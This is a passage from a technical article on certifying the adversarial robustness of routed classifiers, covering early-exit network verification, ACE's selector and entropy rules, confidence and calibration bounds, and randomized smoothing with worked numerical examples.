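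Current verifiers therefore combine the techniques. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first among 13 tools. This program combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation, which bounds each value by linear functions and so tracks some of the values' shared dependence on the input. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programs.

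The competition's time limits average about 100 seconds per query for its CIFAR-100 image classifiers, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 20 minutes for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These figures are limits, not solution times, and the benchmarks include no routed or early-exit classifier.

Until recently, the standard format for such queries also made joint proofs awkward. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input and one output. Users had to merge several networks into one file to verify them together, so the file they verified differed from the files they deployed. Version 2.0 accepts several networks in one query and lets users state conditions linking them. One could therefore declare the selector and a component separately and require their inputs to be equal.

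### Early-exit networks

Early-exit networks are routed classifiers whose components share layers. They have one or more exits partway through, which are small output layers that compute a probability for each class. If the highest probability at an exit exceeds a threshold T, the network returns that class and skips the remaining layers. Component j consists of the layers up to exit j, and the selector chooses the first exit whose highest probability exceeds T. If there is no such exit, the network returns the last layer's prediction.

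Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Efficiency and Safety*, wrote a joint query for these networks. If w is the original label, a counterexample at exit k is an x′ in the ball for which

- some class other than w has a probability above T at exit k;
- w has a probability below T at every earlier exit.

At the last layer there is no threshold, and the other class only needs a higher score than w.

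The second condition does not guarantee that x′ continues past every earlier exit, because a third class might have exceeded T at one of them. If so, the network has already returned a label other than w, and x′ is still a counterexample. Taken over all exits, the query is equivalent to the exact condition above, apart from ties.

The basic algorithm runs this query for every exit and every other class. Elboher and colleagues calculate that a network with two early exits and ten classes needs up to 19 queries. They prove that the algorithm is sound and complete if the underlying verifier is.

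The algorithm also has two shortcuts. One checks whether w's probability stays above T at exit k throughout the ball. If it does, and the earlier exits have no counterexample, the algorithm stops and declares the network robust, because no input in the ball gets past exit k. The other checks whether w's probability is always at least 1 − T. If it is, no other class can exceed T, because the probabilities sum to 1, and the algorithm can skip the separate queries for that exit. With T = 0.9, w only needs a probability of at least 0.1.

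If the probability w stays above the threshold T at the first exit, one proof covers both the selector and the component, because the same probability determines when the network stops and what it returns. If the proof succeeds only at a later exit, the selector may still switch among the exits up to that point, so the method does not require the selector to always choose the same exit.

Verification takes less time when the selector makes the same choice across the ball, so that every input passes through the same layers. Elboher and colleagues call this trace stability. The worst-case time then grows exponentially with the number of neurons up to the exit that all the inputs take, instead of with the size of the whole network.

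They tested the algorithms with α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, at radii from 0.001 to 0.1, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The table gives each algorithm's average time on the cases it proved robust.

| Network | Early exits | Basic algorithm | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six fully connected layers | 3 | 13.0 s | 1.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 2 | 56.9 s | 7.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2 | 409.4 s | 42.6 s |
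| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2 | no proofs | 1,532.4 s |

The shortcuts made proofs about eight to twelve times faster on the three smaller networks, but they did not settle many more cases. On ResNet-18, 159 cases were undecided without the shortcuts and 162 with them. On VGG-16, the number fell from 68 to 53, though the average proof there took over 25 minutes, close to the limit. Either algorithm usually found counterexamples within seconds.

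### A joint query that the verifier could not run

The experiments did not fully test the joint query. It needs a nested "and", which α,β-CROWN did not support, so Elboher and colleagues replaced each query with several smaller ones, one per condition.

Proofs of robustness remain valid under this replacement, because if one condition has no solution, neither does the combination. But separate checks can't prove robustness when each condition has a solution and the combination has none, which is the case that makes a joint query worthwhile. In the example on the line, "x′ ≤ 0.5" and "x′ ≥ 0.7" each have solutions in the ball, but no x′ satisfies both. The completeness proof therefore applies to the algorithm only when the verifier accepts the whole query. Elboher and colleagues name Marabou as a verifier that supports nested "and", and they see no conceptual obstacle to adding this support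 to α,β-CROWN.

The two shortcuts avoid the problem because each bounds only the probability of w at one exit. This may partly explain why they work so well here.

### Does the selector change in practice?

Elboher and colleagues proved ResNet-18 robust on 39 images that normally leave at the first exit. For 37 of them, the proof also finished at the first exit, so the selector chose that exit for every input in the ball around the image.

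On LeNet-5, the algorithm found every counterexample at the first exit, even for images that normally leave at a later one. For those images, the perturbation changed both the selected component and the label, so a certificate for the usual component would not have ruled out the counterexample. But the algorithm checks the first exit first, so later exits may have other counterexamples.

### Adding exits to make proofs easier

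Elboher and colleagues also suggest adding exits to an ordinary network to make it easier to verify. On CIFAR-10, adding exits cut the total time for the robust ResNet-18 cases from 1.55 hours to 0.37 hours. On CIFAR-100, at a radius of 0.001, they proved a ResNet-18 with exits robust on 14 of 25 images, while verification of the version without exits reached the two-hour limit.

But the network with exits is a different classifier from the original, so its certificate does not carry over. A proof that ends at the first exit does not cover the later layers, which classify every input in the original network. The speed comparison is also uncertain, because Elboher and colleagues split the original network's queries in a similar way to treat both networks alike, and they acknowledge that this may not be the best encoding for the original.

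The position of the exit affects how much one can prove. The table compares two versions of ResNet-18 that each have one early exit.

| Exit placed after | Natural accuracy | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| block 1 | 87.57% | 121 | 109 | 190 |
| block 2 | 89.21% | 85 | 108 | 227 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the earlier exit makes the network more robust, because 53% of decided cases are robust with the earlier exit and 44% with the later one. But the earlier exit yields 36 more proofs and 37 fewer undecided cases, with almost the same number of counterexamples. The later-exit network may be just as robust on those inputs, and the verifier may have run out of time to prove it.

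## How is a separate selector network certified?

A cascade uses its certifiers as the selector, so certifying the choice would require working out where in the ball each certifier succeeds. ACE avoids this by training a network to predict whether the certifier will succeed. Bound propagation works on that network as it does on any classifier, and the resulting bounds show which components the selector might choose for inputs in the ball.

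ACE has a selector network in addition to its core network and certification network. Müller and colleagues designed ACE to work with any pair of core and certification networks and to leave the core network unchanged. They also proposed selecting by the entropy of the certification network's output, which requires no third network. Horváth and colleagues note that the separate selector performed much better for deterministic certificates.

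### What the selector learns

Horváth and colleagues describe the selector's task as predicting how difficult an input is to certify. In the simplest form of the task, the selector predicts whether the certifier will succeed if the certification network answers the input.

No dataset includes the labels needed to train the selector, but running the certifier on every training image produces them. An image gets the label 1 if the certification network classifies it correctly with a certificate, and 0 otherwise. A certified mistake should get a 0 because the core network might classify that image correctly. This labeling requires a finished certification network, so eth-sri's *ACE*, the code repository for the paper, recommends training the core and certification networks before the selector.

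A selector that predicted these labels perfectly would remove the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy. The certification network would handle only the images it classifies correctly and the core network would handle the rest, so natural accuracy would be at least as high as the core network's. If the selector's choices were also certifiable, certified accuracy would equal the certification network's. ACE therefore loses accuracy or certificates only where the selector makes a mistake or its choice cannot be certified.

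A mistaken selector cannot cause a false certificate. If it sends a difficult image to the certification network, the certifier still has to prove that the network's prediction is robust, and the proof will fail.

A selector that matched the certifier's result on every input would have the same weakness as a cascade, because its choice would change wherever the certifier starts to fail.

Around a certifiable image, the selector should choose the certification network throughout the ball, even where the certifier fails. Robust training aims for this by applying each training image's label to its whole ball. This is impossible if the balls of two training images with different labels overlap, but distinct photographs usually differ by far more than these small radii.

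### Training the selector for narrow bounds

eth-sri recommends initialising the selector from the trained certification network, and by default the two have the same architecture. The instructions don't explain why, but there are two plausible reasons. The certification network's layers already have fairly tight bounds, and whether an input is certifiable depends on the features that these layers compute. One option retrains only the selector's last layer. The earlier layers of the two networks then remain identical, so a certifier could compute their bounds once and use them for both.

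The selector can be trained with interval bounds in the same way as a classifier. Suppose its score s lies between 0 and 1, and interval bound propagation gives the limits l and u over the ball. The worst case for an image with label 1 is a score of l, and the worst case for an image with label 0 is a score of u. With the usual logarithmic loss, the robust part of the training loss is

−ln(l) for label 1, and −ln(1 − u) for label 0

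For an image with label 1, the interval [0.62, 0.91] gives a loss of 0.48, while [0.44, 0.80] gives 0.82. If the label were 0, the second interval would give a loss of 1.61, because the score might be as high as 0.80. Training thus raises the lower limit for certifiable images and reduces the upper limit for the others.

The full loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss at x and this robust loss. The code starts with all the weight on the ordinary loss, then gradually shifts some of it to the robust loss and increases the radius. *Certified Adversarial Training*, an online tutorial, explains that training at a large radius from the start often fails.

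The other training method in the repository is COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). At successive layers, COLT encloses the values the layer can produce over the ball in a convex region, searches that region for the values that most increase the loss, and trains the later layers on them. Its settings include how many layers to attack, how much to enlarge the radius for early layers, and how strongly to penalise ReLUs whose input can change sign within the ball.

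COLT uses zonotopes, which are tighter than intervals because they track where the uncertainty in each value comes from. Suppose a network takes the input x = 0.5 + 0.1e, where e is between −1 and 1, and computes u = 2x and v = x. Intervals treat u and v as if they could vary independently, so they bound u − v by 0.5 ± 0.3. A zonotope stores u as 1 + 0.2e and v as 0.5 + 0.1e, so u − v is 0.5 + 0.1e, or 0.5 ± 0.1. When a ReLU's input can change sign, the zonotope adds a new variable to cover the approximation error. *ERAN*, a verifier from the same research group, also supports zonotopes for sigmoid and tanh units.

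The certifier should use the same kind of bounds as the training method. eth-sri specifies zonotopes for networks trained with COLT and intervals for networks trained with interval bounds. A network trained with zonotopes may have interval bounds that are too wide to prove anything.

### Certifying one input

Suppose the selector chooses the certification network when its score is at least 0.5, and the core network otherwise. Certification at a given radius then takes three steps:

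1. Compute the lower and upper limits of the selector's score over the ball.
2. Compare these limits with the threshold to list the components that might be reachable.
3. Certify every component on the list at the same radius, and check that they all predict the same label at x.

If the limits are [0.62, 0.91], the score stays above 0.5 throughout the ball, so the selector always chooses the certification network and the certifier can ignore the core network. If the certification network has a certificate for "cat" at this radius, so does ACE.

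If the limits are [0.44, 0.80], the threshold lies between them, so the certifier has to allow for both choices. A certificate for "cat" from the certification network is no longer enough, because the rule for reachable components requires the core network to predict "cat" at x and have a certificate too.

If the limits are [0.12, 0.37], only the core network is reachable, so ACE has a certificate only if the core network does.

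Changing the threshold after training doesn't invalidate the limits, because they apply to the selector's score rather than to the routing decision. The table shows which components the certifier must consider at three thresholds.

| Limits of the score | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.62, 0.91] | certification | certification | both |
| [0.44, 0.80] | certification | both | both |
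| [0.12, 0.37] | core | core | core |

Some versions of ACE give the certification network a lower-resolution copy of the image. The attacker perturbs the original, so the certificate has to account for the resizing. If each pixel of the small image is the average of four original pixels, and each of those can change by at most 2/255, the average can't change by more than 2/255. An ℓ∞ certificate on the small image therefore covers the same radius on the original. This guarantee could fail for resizing methods that give some pixels negative weights, which can amplify a perturbation.

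### Why the core network usually has no certificate

ACE's code tries to certify the core network by default, but eth-sri recommends turning this off. The core networks did not undergo certified training and are usually much larger than the certification networks, so certification is seldom feasible or successful. Skipping this step is safe, since at worst ACE misses a certificate it might have obtained.

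Without a core certificate, ACE can certify an input only if the selector's lower limit reaches the threshold. Inputs near the threshold are therefore the least favourable. Suppose an image has a selector score of 0.66 before any perturbation and limits of [0.44, 0.80]. The certification network answers it, so ACE loses the core network's higher accuracy on this image but gains no certificate. The certifier does not need to examine the certification network, since no result there could make the image certifiable.

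The selector may not change its choice within the ball. If the true range of the score were 0.53 to 0.72, every point of the ball would go to the certification network, and the certificate would fail only because the bounds are loose. Tighter bounds from zonotopes or branch and bound might then recover the certificate. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would also work for this image, but it would send other images to the certification network, including some that the network misclassifies.

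Some large networks can be certified. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced an architecture designed for deterministic certification that scales to deeper networks than earlier designs did. This architecture could serve as a stronger certification network in ACE, but it offers no way to certify an existing core network chosen only for its accuracy.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

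With the core network uncertified, one can calculate both accuracies for any threshold τ from the same set of bounds. Let F1 be the certification network and F2 the core network. Natural accuracy is the share of test inputs for which

s(x) ≥ τ and F1(x) is correct, or s(x) < τ and F2(x) is correct

and certified accuracy is the share for which

l ≥ τ and F1 is correct at x with a certificate

Raising the threshold can only reduce certified accuracy, because the selector's lower limit reaches the threshold on fewer inputs. Natural accuracy usually rises because the core network answers more inputs. At any threshold, certified accuracy cannot exceed what the certification network achieves alone.

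Müller and colleagues reported 90.1% natural accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. They describe this as the first result to combine high natural accuracy with non-trivial certified accuracy, and say earlier methods lost much more natural accuracy at a similar certified accuracy.

The single residual network that Wong and colleagues trained for the same radius in 2018 had a natural accuracy of 68.3% and a certified accuracy of 53.9%. ACE's natural accuracy was 21.8 percentage points higher, but its certified accuracy was 26.4 points lower. ACE suits a user who needs high accuracy on unaltered images and can accept that most predictions have no certificate.

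These figures do not show how ACE compares with the best single networks today. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, found that papers often compared their methods with numbers quoted from earlier work, even when the verifiers and computing budgets differed. It also found that researchers systematically under-tuned their training settings, so better tuning could make the older baselines stronger than their published results suggest. Kaulen and colleagues warn against evidence that consists of a single pair of accuracies, such as 90.1% and 27.5%.

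*Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) adjusts the strength of certification to each training input and reports a better balance of standard and certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Such methods are alternatives to ACE, but they could also be used to train a better certification network for it.

### Two estimates of accuracy under attack

The code can evaluate the core network separately from the other two networks and then combine the results. This gives the same natural and certified accuracies as evaluating ACE as a whole, because natural accuracy depends only on each network's output at x, and certified accuracy already uses a separate proof for each network.

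Accuracy under attack is harder to reconstruct, because separate attacks may find the selector's choice and the component's mistake at different points. eth-sri therefore provides two approximate lower bounds, both based on projected gradient descent. They differ in how they decide which components an attacker can reach:

- Empirical reachability counts a component if an attack on the selector finds a point where the selector chooses it.
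- Certified reachability counts a component unless the selector's bounds rule it out.

An input then counts as robust if the attacks fail on every component counted as reachable. Certified reachability includes every component the selector could choose, but loose bounds may add some it never chooses. Empirical reachability avoids these additions, but its attack may miss a reachable component. With the same attacks on the components, certified reachability therefore gives the lower robustness estimate.

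According to eth-sri, both estimates are typically well below ACE's accuracy under a direct attack. The earlier example on the line, where the model always returns "cat", shows how this happens. An attack on the selector shows that it can choose either A or B, and attacks on A and B each produce a point with the label "dog". Both estimates therefore count the input as vulnerable, although the selector never chooses a component at a point where that component is wrong.

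Neither estimate is a guarantee, because both depend on the strength of the attacks.

### More than two components

With K components, the selector can compute a score g₁, …, g_K for each and choose the highest. Component j is unreachable if some other component i has a higher score everywhere in the ball:

the minimum of gᵢ(x′) − gⱼ(x′) over the ball is greater than 0

As with class scores, bounding this difference directly is tighter than bounding each score separately. For example, suppose the selector's last layer receives two features, a between 0.7 and 1.3 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, and computes

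g₁ = 2a + b, g₂ = 2a − b, g₃ = 3 − a

The scores at the middle of these ranges are 2.5, 1.5 and 2.0, so the selector chooses component 1. The table compares the two ways of checking whether another component could score higher.

| Comparison | Lowest g₁ minus highest rival | Direct lower bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ and g₂ | 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4 | 0.8 |
| g₁ and g₃ | 1.8 − 2.3 = −0.5 | −0.5 |

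Separate bounds on g₁ and g₂ cannot exclude component 2 because they combine a low value of a in g₁ with a high value of a in g₂, although both scores use the same a. In the difference g₁ − g₂ = 2b, a cancels and the difference is always at least 0.8, so component 2 is unreachable. Component 3 stays on the list under either method.

The same argument works for any linear last layer. Let wᵢ and wⱼ be the weights for the two scores, and let r be the vector of half-widths of the features. Separate bounds subtract (|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|)·r from the score difference at the centre, while the direct bound subtracts |wᵢ − wⱼ|·r. The direct bound never subtracts more, and it subtracts less whenever an uncertain feature has weights of the same sign in both scores. For g₁ and g₃, the direct bound is no tighter because the weights on a have opposite signs and g₃ does not use b.

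Interval bounds allow this cancellation only in the last layer. Zonotopes and linear bound propagation can carry it further back.

With two components, ACE's single score can already include this improvement. If a selector computes g₁ and g₂ and converts them to probabilities in the usual way, the probability of component 1 is

1 / (1 + e^−(g₁ − g₂))

The probability depends only on the difference g₁ − g₂ and exceeds 0.5 exactly when g₁ is greater than g₂. One can therefore bound the difference directly and convert those bounds into bounds on the probability.

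For larger K, the certifier should compare all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, not only those that include the component chosen at x, because another component may rule out component j even if the chosen one does not. Eight components give 28 pairs, but with interval bounds the certifier needs to repeat only the last layer's computation for each pair.

Even exact pairwise bounds can leave an unreachable component on the list. Suppose t ranges from −1 to 1 over the ball, and the scores are t, −t and −0.1. The selector never chooses the third component, because either t or −t is always at least 0. But t falls below −0.1 at one end of the range and −t does at the other, so neither pairwise comparison rules out the third component over the whole ball. Splitting the ball at t = 0 rules it out, because the first component scores higher than the third on one side and the second scores higher on the other.

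## How is an entropy or confidence rule certified?

ACE's other way of choosing a component needs no selector network. If the certification network puts nearly all its probability on one class, it classifies the input. Otherwise, the core network does.

The softmax function turns the certification network's logits z₁, …, z_K into class probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Their entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes:

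H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

Horváth and colleagues take the logarithm to base K, the number of classes, so H is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has an equal share. With a selection threshold θ, the rule is

S(x) = 1 if H(x) ≤ θ, and S(x) = 0 otherwise

Proving that the certification network answers everywhere in the ball requires an upper bound on H of at most θ, and proving that it answers nowhere in the ball requires a lower bound above θ. Both bounds follow from the logit box, which the certifier already computes to certify the network's label.

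### The highest entropy in the box

In natural logarithms, the entropy equals

H = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − m, with m = p₁z₁ + … + p_K z_K

where m is the average logit, weighted by probability. (Dividing by ln K converts the result to base K.) Differentiating gives

∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(zᵢ − m)

Raising a logit that lies below the mean therefore increases the entropy, and raising one that lies above it reduces the entropy. At the maximum, each logit is as close to the mean as its limits lᵢ and uᵢ allow:

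zᵢ = clip(c, lᵢ, uᵢ)

Here clip returns c if c lies between the two limits, and the nearer limit otherwise. The number c must equal the weighted mean of the clipped logits.

A one-dimensional search finds c. Each step clips a trial value to each interval and computes the mean of the resulting logits. The solution lies on the same side of the trial value as the mean, so each step can halve the remaining range.

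The search cannot settle on a wrong solution. Near a solution, raising c by a small amount raises the mean by P times that amount, where P is the total probability of the logits that move with c. If P is less than 1, the mean rises more slowly than c and stays below it for all larger c. P equals 1 only if all the logits move with c, and then they are all equal and the entropy is 1, the highest possible value.

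Suppose three logits have the limits [4, 5], [0, 1] and [−1, 0.5]. The search starts at c = 2, and clipping c to each range gives the logits (4, 1, 0.5), whose weighted mean is 3.76. Clipping 3.76 gives the same logits, so the search stops. The entropy there is 0.285, compared with 0.126 at the centre of the box. The certification network is therefore certified to answer throughout the ball if the threshold is 0.3, but not if it is 0.2, even though the entropy at the centre is well below 0.2.

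In this example the maximum is at a corner of the box, but a certifier that tried only corners would be unsound. With two logits in [1, 2] and [0, 3], the highest entropy at any corner is 0.84, but both logits can equal 1.5, which gives an entropy of 1. Stopping the search early also gives a value slightly below the true maximum, so a careful implementation adds a small allowance for numerical error.

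### When the same bound certifies the label

If the threshold is below ln 2 (log_K 2 for entropy in base K), the entropy bound also proves that the label stays the same throughout the ball. Suppose some input in the ball had a different label. Because the network's output changes continuously, the top two classes would have equal probabilities somewhere on the straight line between that input and the original. Neither probability could exceed one half there, so the entropy would be at least ln 2, which the bound rules out.

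This limit is 0.63 for three classes, 0.30 for ten and 0.10 for a thousand. In the three-class example, the bound of 0.285 is below the limit, so it certifies both the choice of component and the label. If a bound is above the limit, the label must be certified separately.

### The lowest entropy in the box

If only one logit varies, the entropy rises until that logit reaches the weighted mean and then falls, so the lowest entropy on an interval is at one of its ends. Applying this to each logit in turn shows that the lowest entropy in the box is at a corner.

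The example has eight corners, and the lowest entropy is 0.052, at (5, 0, −1). The range [0.052, 0.285] leads to three different conclusions, depending on the threshold:

| Threshold θ | Components the certifier must consider |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | certification network |
| 0.2 | both |
| 0.04 | core network |

Ten classes give 1,024 corners, which is still manageable, but one cannot enumerate the corners for a thousand classes. A looser bound takes far less work. If no class can have a probability above P anywhere in the box, and P is at least one half, then

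H ≥ −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

because merging all the other classes into one can only reduce the entropy. In the example P is 0.991 and the bound is 0.047, slightly below the exact 0.052.

ACE seldom benefits from a lower bound, because its core network normally has no certificate.

### Logits that move together

The logit box treats the logits as independent, although they all depend on the same input. Suppose the three logits in the example are actually

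4.5 + t, 0.5 + t, −0.25 + 1.5t

with t between −0.5 and 0.5. They fill exactly the same three intervals, but they rise and fall together, so the entropy only varies between 0.118 and 0.135. A threshold of 0.2 is then safe at every point of the ball, even though the box cannot prove it.

Bounding the differences between logits recovers much of this loss. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the entropy depends only on these differences. The second logit is always 4 below the first, and the third is between 4.5 and 5 below it. The same search over these intervals gives a highest entropy of 0.135, which is the exact maximum in this example.

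Label certifiers often compute such differences anyway, but with interval bounds, errors still accumulate from layer to layer (*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, 2023).

Bounding the differences does not always improve the entropy bound, because the intervals do not account for the first logit appearing in every difference. Both methods give valid upper bounds, so a certifier can compute both and use the lower one.

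### Rules based on top probability or margin

A selector can also compare the highest class probability with a threshold T and use the certification network if the probability is at least T. Bounding this rule requires no search. As *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes, the probability of class y increases with its own logit and decreases with every other logit. The probability is therefore lowest in the box when y's logit is at its lower limit and all the other logits are at their upper limits. Reversing every limit gives the highest probability.

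To certify that the certification network answers, it is enough to show that the probability of one class stays at or above T. If T is above one half, this also certifies the label, since no other class can have a higher probability. To certify that the core network answers, we must show that the highest possible probability of every class is below T.

The same calculation works whatever makes the logits vary. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) applies it to a fixed input while the network's weights vary within intervals, to get a lower bound on the probability of the correct class that holds for every permitted update.

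The third rule compares the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, with a threshold τ. If class y has the highest logit, the margin is at least the lower limit of y's logit minus the highest upper limit among the other logits. Bounding the logit differences directly again gives a bound that is at least as tight. The table gives all three quantities for the example box.

| Quantity | Lowest in the box | At the centre | Highest in the box |
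|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.052 | 0.126 | 0.285 |
| Top probability | 0.926 | 0.974 | 0.991 |
| Margin | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Entropy and top probability depend on all the classes, so their bounds weaken as the number of classes grows. Suppose the top logit has a lower limit of 10 and every other logit has an upper limit of 2. The margin is at least 8 however many classes there are. But going from ten classes to a thousand raises the highest possible normalized entropy from 0.012 to 0.33 and lowers the lowest possible top probability from 0.997 to 0.75, because the bounds allow all the other logits to reach their upper limits at once.

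The margin rule also works with a Lipschitz constant L. Moving the input by an ℓ2 distance d reduces the margin by at most √2·L·d, so the certification network keeps answering, with the same label, within a radius of

(margin − τ) / (√2·L)

The tiny network from the first section has a margin of 0.7 and L = 2.30, which gave a certified radius of 0.215 for its label. If it were the certification network and τ were 0.3, the routed model's certified radius would be 0.123.

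If τ = √2·L·ε, the certification network answers exactly when its own label has a certificate at radius ε, so the rule is a cascade with that network as its first component. Certifying the choice at radius ε requires a margin of at least 2√2·L·ε. The same margin is needed to certify the label at radius 2ε, the doubled radius that makes a cascade's certificate sound.

### Training for the entropy rule

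A loss that only rewards correct labels encourages low entropy on every training image, including those the network cannot certify. For the entropy rule, worst-case entropy should be below θ on certifiable images, and entropy above θ on the others.

eth-sri therefore recommends retraining the finished certification network with an additional entropy loss, whose weight is typically 0.5. The user enters the threshold with a minus sign, so −0.4 allows an entropy of up to 0.4. Negative entropy works like the score of a separate selector, in that a higher value favours the certification network.

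Training can use the bounds above to target the worst case. The search for c also gives the logits at which the entropy is highest, and the derivative gives the effect of changing each one. On a certifiable image, training can raise the lower limit of the top logit and reduce the upper limits of the others, which also makes the label easier to certify.

On an image that should go to the core network, the classification loss rewards a confident answer while the entropy loss penalizes one, and both act on the same weights. A separate selector avoids this conflict because training it doesn't alter the certification network. It also has a single score to bound instead of K logits. These differences may help explain why the separate selector performed better in ACE, although Horváth and colleagues found the entropy rule more effective under randomized smoothing.

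The entropy rule still needs less computation per input, because one set of bounds on the certification network covers both the label and the choice of component.

### Low entropy without robustness

Low entropy at an input does not show that the prediction is correct or robust. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 changes none of its labels, so the network makes the same mistakes and the nearest input with a different label is just as far away. In the tiny network, whose scores were 0.8 and 0.1, this would reduce the entropy from 0.92 to 0.01, but the nearest input with a different label would still be 0.313 away.

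Attackers can also change a network's confidence without changing its label. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) made such attacks in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* and measured their effect on calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence.

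For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, an attack with radius 2/255 raised this error from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing any predicted label. The attack reduced the probability of the true class, which makes correct predictions less confident and tends to make wrong ones more confident. Training against ordinary attacks helped, but another version of the attack still raised the error of a network trained this way from 9.03% to 13.54%.

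In a routed model with a confidence rule, an attacker who lowers the certification network's confidence below the threshold sends the input to the core network, even if the certification network's label has a certificate.

### From confidence bounds to certified calibration

Emde and colleagues also derive guarantees on calibration under attack. They assume two certificates for each input, one showing that the label is constant over the ball and one giving lower and upper limits, l and u, on its confidence. Their limits come from randomized smoothing, but limits from a logit box would work the same way.

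One measure of calibration that they bound is the top-label Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for correct predictions, or 0 for wrong ones. Since no label can change, the worst case is a confidence of l for each correct prediction and u for each wrong one. An input therefore contributes at most

(1 − l)² if the prediction is correct, and u² if it is wrong

Suppose one correct prediction has confidence 0.9 with limits [0.7, 0.95], and one wrong prediction has confidence 0.6 with limits [0.5, 0.8]. The Brier score is 0.185 without an attack and at most 0.365 with one.

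The expected calibration error is harder to bound because errors within a bin can cancel. If both predictions are in the same bin, the average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.5, a gap of 0.25. The confidences that maximise the Brier score, 0.7 and 0.8, leave this gap unchanged, but raising both confidences to their upper limits increases it to 0.375. An attacker can also move predictions between bins.

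Emde and colleagues express this problem as a mixed-integer program that chooses a bin and a confidence for every prediction. They solve it only approximately, so the true worst-case calibration error may be higher than their estimate. The bound on the Brier score is exact for the given limits.

A routed model can use the confidence limits directly. If the lower limit is at least T, the model uses the certification network for every input in the ball. The calibration bounds are less useful for routing because they average over many inputs and so cannot show which side of the threshold a particular input stays on.

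Certifying the calibration of the whole routed model would require limits that cover every reachable component. If the core network is reachable and has no certificate, an attacker might obtain a wrong answer with confidence 1. That input then contributes 1, the highest possible value, to the worst-case Brier score. When most inputs have no certificate, as with ACE on CIFAR-10, the bound for the whole model is weak.

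### Bounds from the local slope

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, estimate how far an attack can change the confidence of an existing classifier. Their method needs no retraining and works with any differentiable network. For each confidence bin, it adds three terms:

calibration error on unaltered data + allowance for sampling error + L·R

R is the ℓ2 radius of the ball, and L is the steepest slope of the confidence at any of the bin's data points.

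The bound is not a sound certificate, because the slope at x can be much smaller than the slope elsewhere in the ball. Consider a two-class model whose first class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−10z)), where z is the input. At z = 1 the confidence is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.0005, so the bound limits the change in confidence to 0.0005 when the input moves by 1. But at z = 0 the confidence is 0.5. Softmax outputs flatten near 0 and 1, so the estimate can be most misleading at high confidence, where a selection rule would rely on it.

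The bound can fail even if L is correct, because Fillioux and colleagues calculate the allowance for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality. This inequality limits the difference between the accuracy on a random sample and the true accuracy, but not how many labels an attacker can change.

The bound failed in some of the experiments by Fillioux and colleagues, who tested 11 medical image datasets at a radius of 0.1. For vision transformers, on the eight datasets with similar training and test images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins on average, depending on the model and the attack. On the other three datasets, the average for a ResNet-18 fell to 23% under two of the attacks. The comparison methods did worse on the first eight datasets, but the bound is still not a proof.

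Their treatment of bin boundaries does apply to routing. They keep only the predictions whose confidence is at least L·R from the edge of its bin, so a perturbation cannot move it into another bin. A selection threshold T is the same kind of boundary. If L is a proven limit on the slope throughout the ball, a confidence of at least T + L·R at x certifies that the certification network answers at every point within R of x.

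## How does randomized smoothing certify the selector and the classifier together?

The entropy bounds in the previous section start from a logit box, but bound propagation cannot produce a useful box for networks large enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Randomized smoothing certifies an entropy rule without a box, by adding noise to the image many times and counting how often the entropy is below the threshold.

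Horváth and colleagues use this approach in ACES, the smoothed version of ACE. ACES replaces the selector and the certification network with majority votes, marked with a bar in the formula:

F(x) = S̄(x)·F̄1(x) + (1 − S̄(x))·F2(x)

S̄(x) is the choice that S returns most often on noisy copies of x, and F̄1(x) is the label that F1 returns most often on those copies. The core network F2 runs once per image, on the original without noise. The certification network runs about 100,000 times per image, so even a much larger core network adds almost nothing to the total computation.

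The certificate covers S̄, not S. If a developer certifies the vote but saves time in deployment by running S once on each clean image, the certificate doesn't apply to the deployed model because its selector is different.

### Certifying one image

The certification procedure, CERTIFY, takes an image x, a noise level σ and an error probability α, which is 0.001 in the experiments. It has four steps:

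1. Run S and F1 on 100 noisy copies of x each. The selector's more frequent choice becomes the guess ŝ, and the most frequent label becomes the guess c.
2. Run S and F1 on 100,000 fresh noisy copies each, and count how often S returns ŝ and how often F1 returns c.
3. Turn the two counts into lower confidence limits pS and pA. Each limit has a chance of at most α/2 of exceeding the true probability.
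4. Choose the output from the table.

| Situation | Label | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| ŝ is the certification network, and pS and pA both exceed one half | c | σ·Φ⁻¹(min(pS, pA)) |
| ŝ is the core network, and pS exceeds one half | F2(x) | 0 |
| neither of the above, but F2(x) = c and pA exceeds one half | c | 0 |
| anything else | abstain | 0 |

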